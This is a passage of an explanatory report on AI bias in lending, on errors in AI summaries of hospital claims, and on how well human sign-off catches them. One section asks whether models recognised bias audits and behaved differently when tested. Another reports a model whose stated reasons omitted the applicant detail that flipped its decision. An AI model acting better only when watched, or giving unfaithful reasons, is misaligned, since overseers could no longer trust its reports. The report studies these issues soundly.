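The direction of the racial gap in rates varied more than the averages suggest. When the prompt gave only a credit score and race, Command R quoted Black applicants rates 97 basis points lower, but when the prompt included their full finances, it quoted them rates 23 basis points higher. Given only a credit score and race, Mistral quoted higher rates to Black applicants with poor credit but was also more likely to approve them.

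Cook and Kazinnik also replaced the race label with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. When applications included full finances, the gaps between the two ranged from 1 to 16 basis points. Nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so some of the gap may reflect religion rather than race.

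### Why the results differ

One model, Llama-3.1-8B, appears in three of these studies, and its results range from no detectable difference to a very large one.

| Study | Detail that changed | Financial information in the prompt | Result for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Credit score, income, loan details | No detectable gap in approvals |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Stated race | Credit score only | 59 basis points more for Black applicants |
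| Cook and Kazinnik | Stated race | Credit score, income, debts, loan details | 5 basis points more for Black applicants |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood's minority share and relative income | Income, debts, loan details, no credit score | 12 points more refusals for minority neighbourhoods |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences must come from how researchers tested it. The strength of the racial signal probably explains much of the difference. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) varied the signal but kept the model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the 1,000 real loan applications the same. When the applications stated race, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often. When names signaled race instead, the gap fell to 1.3 points. When the signal was a city with a large or small Black population,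 the approval gap was too small to distinguish from zero, though a 6-basis-point gap in interest rates remained.

A name is a faint and ambiguous signal of race. It also signals social class, as Morla and colleagues point out, so even a clear effect of names would not be purely an effect of race. Agarwal and colleagues never state the applicant's race, but they do give the minority percentage of the neighbourhood's population, which is a much more direct signal than a name or a city.

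Bowen and colleagues assigned each application three different credit scores and found wider racial gaps at the lower scores. The approval gap grew from 8.5 to 13.3 points for applicants one standard deviation below the average score. This supports the suspicion that Agarwal and colleagues' sample of refused applications produced larger gaps than a normal mix of applicants would.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran's models are far larger than Agarwal and colleagues', but Tripathy and Buckmann found parity in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. In Cook and Kazinnik's test with full finances, the gap was 32 basis points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 5 for the 8-billion one. Newer training may still have helped. Giving Agarwal and colleagues' neighbourhood prompt to Vohra and Ravikiran's models would test this, but none of these studies did so.

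The form of the question can also matter. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to distribute charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it. But they allowed tied ranks, so they can't rule out that a forced ranking would produce it.

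The order of the applications affected their ranking. In rankings of four applications of varying quality, the one listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. This is about twice the largest demographic effect measured on the same rankings, although the data are too noisy to establish that the true effect is larger. A lender that uses a model to rank a batch of applications should therefore shuffle them, regardless of what it believes about racial bias. Audits that submit one application at a time avoid this order effect.

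### Whether the models knew it was a test

A model that recognises an audit might behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When four applications differed only in the names, the models described the request in their own words as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they identified it as one every time when they chose from a list of options. They also gave all four applicants the same rank in every case.

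The models also gave the four applications equal ranks when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood detail, and equal ranks are the sensible answer for equal applications. The equal ranks are therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding its preferences. These transparent comparisons also don't show how the models would treat applicants whose files differ.

When the researchers disguised the audit by varying the quality of the four files, the models identified it as a fairness test on their own only 2% of the time. Given a list of options that included a fairness test, they chose it for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of sets that contained no racial contrast, so the list evidently suggested the answer. For single applications, the models never identified the test on their own. Recognition of the test is therefore unlikely to explain the null results on single files.

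Stating an applicant's race outright may be more conspicuous than implying it. In Bowen and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of prompts that labelled the applicant Black, but to nearly all that labelled the applicant white. When the researchers allowed longer answers, it often objected to race being included.

### Whether anti-bias instructions helped

Instructions to avoid bias helped a great deal in one study and unreliably in another. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the rate gap by about 30%.

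Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions, telling the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Finance version of Llama | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
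| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore demographics | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Telling the models to ignore demographics halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, but did little for the finance model and slightly widened it for Qwen. The examiner role widened the gap for three of the four models.

Instructions also changed the reasons models gave. Without instructions, models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. The legal instruction raised this to 35 and the examiner role to 29, while the instruction to ignore demographics lowered it to 15. Under the legal instruction, Qwen cited fewer specific reasons for minority neighbourhoods and used "Other" more. A lender that checked only the specific reasons given for minority applicants might think the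 instruction had worked.

Agarwal and colleagues may have weakened the instructions by sending every prompt in a single fixed chat format, which was not the one Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen were trained on. But there is other evidence that such instructions are brittle. Morla and colleagues cite hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks in which anti-bias prompts worked in bare scenarios but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail.

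Instructions can also create bias. Tripathy and Buckmann used a second model to search for prompts that would make Gemma refuse Black-named applicants without telling it to discriminate by race. The most effective prompt told it to favour applicants whose presentation, "including name and regional markers", suggested social credibility. Gemma then approved 37.6% of white-named applicants and 10.0% of Black-named ones. A lender is unlikely to write such a prompt by accident. A vaguer prompt about fitting the mould of a dependable borrower, which a lender could easily write, produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points.

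Cook and Kazinnik suspect that prompts may only mask bias rather than remove it. They instead adjusted the models' internal activations, which cut the average gap in interest rates by about a third, and by about 70% in the best case. This method requires access to the model's parameters, so a lender that rents a closed model can't use it.

Withholding the information is simpler where it is possible. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, deleting the two neighbourhood figures would make both versions identical. Bowen and colleagues found no significant racial gap in GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates, after adjusting for credit risk, when the prompt did not mention race. But real files contain names, addresses, employers and sometimes universities, and a model that checks documents may need several of these details.

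### What carries over to real lenders

Lenders seldom let a language model approve or refuse a loan on its own, and usually leave the decision to a scoring model or a person. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models typically predict credit risk from tabular data less well than established methods, so lenders have little reason to let them decide.

Cook and Kazinnik agree that the set-up is not standard practice and describe it as a deliberate worst case. But they argue that even if a bank does not automate its decisions, a summary or risk flag from a biased model can influence the person who makes them. Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to use off-the-shelf models as underwriters either. They use mortgages as a test case because the field is so heavily regulated that a model might be expected to behave well there. Disparities in mortgage decisions therefore suggest that similar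 problems could arise in less regulated uses.

These findings are a good reason to test summaries and memos for bias, but they are not evidence that summaries and memos are biased. None of the studies asked a model to write a credit memo or measured how a loan officer responded to one. The risk probably varies a lot by task. A model has little room to treat applicants differently when it copies a monthly income from a pay stub, but much more when it decides whether a bakery's memo should open with its rising sales or its dependence on one customer.

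The gaps should also be compared with those in human lending. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on the Philadelphia Fed's website, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that real lenders' refusal rates for minority and white applicants differed by 1 to 2 percentage points after controlling for observable risk, and that other risk factors explained at least some of that difference. The 1.3-point effect of names on GPT-4 Turbo is similar in size. Agarwal and colleagues' 12-point average for Llama-3.1-8B is much larger, but it comes from a sample of refused applications and a prompt with no credit score, so it does not predict the gap a lender using that model would see.

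Agarwal and colleagues say it remains untested whether a human reviewer would catch such disparities or make them worse. Reading the model's reasoning may not help much. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed a sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 synthetic loan applications and found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change flipped the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. In one example, it called the debt ratio an insurmountable concern in one version of the application and said in the other that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one version.

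## How a hospital record becomes a claims summary, and how accurate such summaries are

Before a hospital claim reaches an insurer, people and software record the patient's care in notes, condense the notes into a discharge summary, and assign billing codes based on both. The insurer may then summarize what it receives. A fact can be lost at any of these steps, and later steps seldom restore it.

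### From the bedside to the recommendation

Suppose a 58-year-old teacher develops cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection, on her left leg. Her family doctor prescribes antibiotic tablets. After four days on them, the redness has spread from her ankle to her knee, and a hospital admits her for three nights of antibiotics through a drip.

The teacher's hospital record begins with an emergency doctor's note, which software may have drafted. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy organisation KFF, describes "ambient scribes" that summarise a patient's visit, with the summary going automatically into the electronic record. Doctors and nurses add notes every day. When she goes home, a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary for her family doctor. Its central part, the hospital course, describes what happened during the stay, and a language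 model built into the hospital's record system can now draft it.

Coders then translate the documents into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. In many payment systems, these codes place the stay in a diagnosis-related group, which largely determines the price. AI can propose codes, but *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management* points out that a proposed code is not a final coding decision. The claim consists mostly of codes, dates and charges, so it shows that the teacher had cellulitis but probably not that the tablets failed.

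To find out more, the insurer needs the medical record. In utilization review, it assesses whether care is medically necessary, either before, during or after treatment. Hospital nurses prepare for this review by writing summaries that make the case for the stay, and Xsolis' *Citizens Medical Center Reduces Denial Rates by 12%* describes software that drafts these summaries. At the insurer, other software can pick out evidence and summarise it for a reviewer. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that insurers' tools often determine whether a patient meets the requirements for approval, and generate recommendations and letters.

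Generative models could therefore write the emergency note, the discharge summary, the hospital's case for payment and the insurer's claims summary. If the scribe leaves the tablets out of the emergency note, no later model can add them back unless another document mentions them.

Repeated summarising has caused errors even within a single hospital's software. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, had built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because those models could not take in a whole record at once, the tool summarised each note, merged the results into daily summaries, extracted the changes from one day to the next, and wrote the hospital course from those changes. The summaries of summaries frequently got the order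 of events wrong.

Newer models can read far more text at once, so a hospital no longer needs this workaround. But an insurer that receives only an AI-written summary and condenses it again is in much the same position as a hospital that used the workaround, however much text the insurer's own model can read.

### Summaries for care and summaries for payment

A discharge summary helps the next doctor decide what to do. The teacher's family doctor needs to know which antibiotic she is taking, when to stop it and what to watch for. The tablets that failed matter less because the family doctor prescribed them.

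The insurer's reviewer has to judge whether the patient needed a hospital bed on each of the three nights, given what the doctors knew at the time. For this, the most important fact in the file may be that the tablets failed, and the follow-up plan hardly matters.

The hospitals and insurers that produce summaries for payment also have a financial interest in the outcome. In *The Power of AI-Guided Initial Review Clinical Summaries*, Xsolis writes that consistent summaries can help documents for insurers "present the strongest relevant evidence". This is a reasonable aim for a hospital, and the company tells nurses to check each draft against the record for omissions and errors. But a summary that selects the strongest evidence for payment is partly an argument. An insurer's instructions can likewise bias its own summary against payment.

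In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three models write letters asking insurers to approve treatment in advance. The letters had accurate diagnoses and well-structured arguments for medical necessity, but they consistently lacked information that insurers require, such as billing codes and the requested length of approval. Scoring only the clinical content had not revealed these gaps.

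### Four kinds of error

Fabrication, which most medical studies call hallucination, is content with no basis in the record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) cites a GPT-4 summary that described a patient with a migraine as having vertigo "likely due to a stroke".

Distortion changes something that is in the record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), one doctor testing an Epic tool noticed that a narrowed valve was described as severe in a heart clinic's note but as moderate in the summary.

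Wrong attribution means attaching a statement that is true of one person, time or source to another. GPT-4 did this in the study by Williams and colleagues when it presented an interim plan from a shift handover as the final plan. In a claim, the same mistake could move a low oxygen reading from the third day to the first, making the last two nights look unnecessary.

An omission is material if the missing fact could change the decision, so whether it is material depends on who is deciding what. The medical literature usually judges omissions by medical importance instead. For example, *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for finding errors in medical summaries, defines omissions as medically important content absent from the summary.

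Researchers also draw the other boundaries inconsistently. Kahl and colleagues counted the valve error as a hallucination, but Williams and colleagues would have called it an inaccuracy, because they reserve "hallucination" for cases where the correct value is nowhere in the original note. Researchers usually have no separate category for wrong attribution, though several of the examples Williams and colleagues list as inaccuracies would belong in one.

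### A true summary that leads to a wrong decision

Suppose the teacher's insurer covers a hospital stay for cellulitis if the patient has signs of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), or if the infection has spread despite at least 48 hours of antibiotic tablets. She had no signs of sepsis, but she clearly meets the condition about tablets. The insurer's model produces this summary:

> A 58-year-old woman had cellulitis of the left lower leg. She had no fever on arrival. Her heart rate and blood pressure were normal, and her white cell count was slightly raised. She received intravenous antibiotics for three days, and the redness receded. She was discharged home on tablets.

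Every sentence in the summary is true, but together they describe a mild infection in a stable patient who went home on tablets and apparently could have started on them. The software finds that neither condition is met and recommends refusing to pay for the stay. Including the sentence "Redness spread from ankle to knee during four days of antibiotic tablets" would have reversed the recommendation.

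The summary could easily leave this fact out. The family doctor's notes may be in another system, so the hospital record might mention the tablets only once, in the emergency doctor's account of her history. The insurer's search step might not select that page, or the model might omit the tablets as background. The omission does more harm if the software then treats "not mentioned" as "did not happen".

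Checking each sentence against the record would not help, since the record supports all of them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains why omissions are harder to detect than fabrications. A checker can look up a fabricated statement in the record. To find an omission, the checker has to read the record, decide which facts matter, and see whether the summary covers them, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

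### What tests in hospitals have found

In a recent test in ordinary care, 11 doctors on a 24-bed Stanford unit received AI-drafted discharge summaries for their patients every morning for ten weeks from August 2025, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). François Grolleau and colleagues published the results in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. The tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote a first draft, refined it using the notes in date order, then cross-checked it and added citations to reduce hallucinations, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

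The doctors used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 would have had no potential for harm if nobody had edited them, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. The other 11 carried at most a risk of mild harm. (Stanford's article puts the number with mild potential at 21, which would bring the total to 110.)

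The summary with the moderate rating recorded that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the omission posed no risk. An insurer might still conclude that the patient could have continued the same treatment at home from the day of the switch to tablets.

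These rates may make the tool look more accurate than it is. Doctors commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, and the unused drafts were probably worse on average. The low hallucination rate is more convincing, because the tool had a step designed to catch hallucinations. That step could do little about omissions, which leave no sentence to check.

epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives three reasons why facts were missing. Some events happened after the tool had written its overnight draft, some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes, and in other cases the model did not recognise that a detail was important. A better model might fix the last of these, but it cannot summarise results that nobody gives it.

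Lin and colleagues searched for omissions much more deliberately. They used 3,500 of 5,000 past hospital admissions to train a model to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would carry over into the summary. For each of 25 admissions held out of training, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a hospital course, the trained model picked the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it, and a language model checked which of those were missing. Two clinicians then independently judged the top ten candidate omissions for each summary.

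Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. On average, they agreed on 2.8 omissions per summary, while at least one of them confirmed 5.6. They therefore disagreed about roughly half of the omissions that either accepted, which suggests that even specialists have no settled standard for what a summary must contain. The clinicians saw no decoy sentences, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed anything on the list. They also judged only the candidates that the software had found, so the true number of omissions could be higher.

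Williams and colleagues used older models on an easier task. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarised 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco, using a single note of about 800 words for each visit. None of these patients was admitted to a hospital ward. Two emergency doctors in training reviewed each summary, and a senior doctor settled disagreements where necessary. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one error of each type.

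| Error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy: the note contradicts it | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination: the note has no basis for it | 64% | 42% |
| Omission: relevant information is missing | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

A senior doctor then scored GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 for none to 7 for death. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. One was the invented stroke, another was leaving out an eye pressure measurement, and the third was leaving out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke team.

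The hallucination rate is partly an artefact of redaction. In the largest group of hallucinations, 15 in all, GPT-4 filled in words that the researchers' hospital had blacked out to protect patients' privacy. Redaction does not explain the omissions, which occurred in 10% of GPT-4's accounts of how the patient's illness had developed, where a doctor would normally record that tablets had failed.

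Small and colleagues gave ten junior doctors two summaries of the hospital course for each of 100 stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone in New York. One was written by a doctor and the other by AI, and the junior doctors weren't told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctor-written text.

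Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They found the AI versions more complete but slightly more prone to fabrication. They preferred the doctor's version on fabrication in 26% of 200 comparisons, usually by a small margin, and the AI version in 9.5%. Small and colleagues did not count errors per summary or score harm, so their results can't be compared with the percentages from San Francisco or Stanford. The results do show that some AI errors remained after a hurried human edit.

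### Why the results differ

The four studies that counted omissions looked for them in quite different ways.

| Study | Model | How reviewers looked for omissions | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Doctors commented on drafts about their own patients | Omissions in 25 of 100 summaries |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two clinicians judged a list of likely omissions | Omissions in 24 of 25 summaries |
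| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Two doctors compared each summary with one short note | Omissions in 47 of 100 summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Ten doctors left comments while trying out the tool | 46 reports of missing information on 147 summaries |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summaries in the first two rows. Different drafting methods may explain some of the gap between 25% and 96%, but differences in how people looked for omissions probably explain more. A busy doctor has to think of a missing fact to notice it, while a reviewer given a list of ten candidates only has to say whether each one matters. The Stanford doctors' 25% is therefore best read as the rate of omissions that doctors noticed and thought worth reporting.

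The comparisons with doctors' summaries conflict too. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of AI and doctors' summaries from a Dutch hospital, where Epic's tool ran on GPT-4o. The AI versions were less complete than the doctors' versions, similarly correct and more concise. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%. Nobody had edited the AI versions, whereas Small and colleagues' reviewers saw versions that junior doctors had improved. The Dutch tool also received laboratory results and vital signs only if someone had mentioned them in a note.

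The older figures are now mostly of historical interest. The two GPT-4 versions in the table date from 2023, and the tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so some summaries covered just two notes. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro now has successors, and Stanford switched off its own tool in April 2026 to make way for one from the supplier of its record system.

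Newer models seem to have reduced false statements in summaries faster than omissions, a pattern that may outlast the specific error rates. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, inaccuracies fell by nearly three-quarters and hallucinations by a third, while omissions barely changed. At Stanford, with a much newer model, omissions were again the most common error and hallucinations were rare. This matters for claims because a reviewer who finds no false statements in a hundred summaries has good reason to trust the next one, but may not know what any of them left out.

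### Summaries that insurers use

No public study appears to measure how accurately an insurer's AI summarises real hospital records for payment decisions. Mello and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that concrete evidence of how well AI tools work in insurance "remains scarce".

The closest research is *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prototype that extracts facts such as the severity of an injury from medical notes, phone transcripts and claims staff's notes. Two clinicians rated its accuracy on synthetic workers' compensation claims at 4 out of 5 or better in every category. A language model had written each claim's documents from a single master profile so that the facts would agree, whereas real files contain contradictions, bad scans and gaps. The prototype is also designed for actuaries, who estimate what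 claims will cost, and does not decide whether a hospital stay was necessary.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could handle an insurer's review of a simulated request from start to finish, using a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, passed 41.3% of these tasks. Newer models would probably do better. An agent could fail by sending a case to the wrong reviewer, so the score does not measure how accurately it summarised the patient's record.

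Some vendor figures measure business results for hospitals rather than the accuracy of summaries. Xsolis, for example, advertises a 12% reduction in denial rates at a hospital that uses its AI summaries. Denials could fall because the summaries include facts that nurses used to miss or because they are more persuasive, and the figure doesn't show which.

The hospital studies don't fill this gap, because they all measured summaries against what clinicians considered important. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), which describes the development of the Stanford tool, clinicians listed the key facts and several models voted on whether a summary included them. Lin and colleagues based their standard on what doctors had put in past summaries. If doctors tend to leave out details like the failed tablets, a summary of the teacher's stay could omit them and still pass either test.

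Some omissions that were harmless at Stanford could decide a claim. According to a passage of the paper quoted by TechTarget, one common type was "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses", and the omissions did not alter immediate management. Suppose a man arrives with chest pain and doctors keep him overnight because they can't rule out a heart attack. The cause turns out to be acid reflux. His family doctor can treat him knowing only the final diagnosis, but a reviewer who sees only that diagnosis will conclude that the hospital kept him overnight for acid reflux.

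The readers also differ. The Stanford doctors were treating the patients and could fill in what a draft left out, while an insurer's nurse has never met the teacher and may know only what is on the screen. The nurse therefore has less to check a summary against, though how much the summary affects the nurse's judgement is a separate question.

Finally, the harm scores leave out financial harm from payment errors. The scale Williams and colleagues used runs from inconvenience through bodily injury to death. If the insurer refuses to pay for the teacher's three nights in the hospital after she has gone home cured, she or the hospital could lose thousands of dollars, but the omission that caused the refusal would score at most 1, for emotional distress or inconvenience.

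## Human sign-off and appeal as checks on wrong outputs

If a summary leaves out the teacher's failed tablets, a nurse at the insurer can still find them in the hospital record, and if the insurer refuses to pay, the teacher or the hospital can appeal. Insurers often say a medical professional makes the final decision on a denial, as Mello and colleagues note, and TD says a human adjudicator decides its mortgages. But human sign-off (a person's approval before an AI output takes effect) catches an error only if that person is in a position to find it.

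### What a reviewer needs

The nurse needs the hospital record itself, because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing. But insurers reviewing requests to approve treatment in advance lack direct access to patients' records and rely on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical staff at hospitals and doctors' offices, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026).

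The nurse also needs time. Skimming a 300-page record at ten seconds a page takes 50 minutes, so a nurse with ten minutes per case will have to rely on the summary, whatever the insurer's policy requires. Seeing why the tablets matter also takes expertise. Mello and colleagues write that insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical training, work under extreme time pressure and may not know how generative models fail.

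Finally, the nurse must have the authority to overrule the recommendation and must not suffer for using it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases for the insurer Cigna for nearly 15 years. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, which prevented an almost certain denial. She also found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. Day says her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster.

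This is one doctor's account, and people, not AI, had prepared the files. It shows that a careful reviewer can catch errors and why an employer's speed targets might discourage such care, but it can't show how often reviewers catch errors.

### Approving first, or watching and stepping in

Under TD's arrangement, the adjudicator must approve or refuse a mortgage application before it goes any further. With monitoring, by contrast, the system acts by itself while a person watches the results and can stop or reverse them. Monitoring needs far fewer staff, but the person has to notice a problem among thousands of cases that nobody has asked them to examine.

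Monitoring suits actions that are easy to undo. If an agent puts a bakery's loan file in the wrong queue, an officer can move it back the next morning. A refusal letter is harder to undo, because a bus driver who receives one may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate before anyone notices that the agent misread a pay stub. The power to intervene is of little use unless the system waits long enough for someone to use it.

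A deployer can also base the form of oversight on the outcome. Mello and colleagues favour a system in which software approves clearly allowable requests and a medical professional reviews the more complex ones. Most requests would need little human attention, since Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace standard Medicare) approved more than 93% of requests for advance approval from 2019 to 2023. A mistaken automatic approval costs the insurer money, but a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment.

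### How often people follow wrong advice

Even a reviewer with the full record may read it differently after seeing the summary. Mello and colleagues worry that AI summaries give reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial, even if this saves less time.

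Two psychological effects could be at work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure or opinion a person sees to influence their later judgement. A nurse who has just read that the teacher had a mild infection may search the record for signs of one.

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports a similar, growing concern among bank leaders about "automation complacency", in which workers miss a model's mistakes because it is usually right. *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) adds that AI can bolster bad decisions. Both are worries rather than measured effects, but several experiments have tested how people respond to wrong advice.

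In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI, their estimates crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38, which the researchers reported as an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

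The 7% is easy to misread because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If, for example, the AI had contradicted an expert's correct judgement in only 140 of them, the experts would have abandoned that judgement in 27% of those cases.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues is closer to claims work because it used a language model. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received sound suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given sound suggestions scored about 85%, and the others scored about 73%. Since no group worked without AI, part of that gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice.

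Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

In lending, a risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) ran an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, some of whom decided on government home-improvement loans. Seeing a score made participants more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Professional loan officers might react less strongly, but the result is a reason not to judge a score only by how well it predicts default.

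The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A bank creates much the same conditions if its loan officers can accept a recommendation more easily than reject it.

There is also evidence against a large effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs, which included all four that found no bias.

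The survey's explanation is that people check carefully when they have a reason to. This suggests that a hospital doctor who will see the patient tomorrow is likely to check carefully. An insurer's nurse with a daily quota has medical knowledge like the doctor's but incentives similar to the crowd worker's, so it is hard to say which results apply to the nurse.

One possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method seems to weaken anchoring without making people better at telling good advice from bad.

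None of these experiments involved nurses reviewing insurance claims, and most tested wrong answers rather than missing facts. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of omissions than of wrong answers, since omissions are harder to spot.

### The Cigna PxDx case

The best-known example of sign-off without review does not involve a language model. In autumn 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors signed the denial letter. ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that the same director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

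Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of tests and treatments with the diagnoses that justify each one, and software compares the codes on a bill with the list. Cigna pays if they match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

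Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The 1.2 seconds is only an average, and if doctors signed in batches, many claims probably got no individual look.

The savings came partly from skipping the review. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million.

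In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said the media had misrepresented a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It adds that the check takes place after treatment, so it does not prevent care, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

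The 94% figure and the 300,000 denials could both be right. If those denials were the remaining 6% of claims, about 5 million claims went through PxDx in the two months. Neither number shows how many denials were wrong.

Cigna says that PxDx uses no AI, and in court it denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). Software that compares codes by fixed rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though far simpler than a machine-learning model. The distinction hardly matters for sign-off, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't catch a mistake made by either kind of software.

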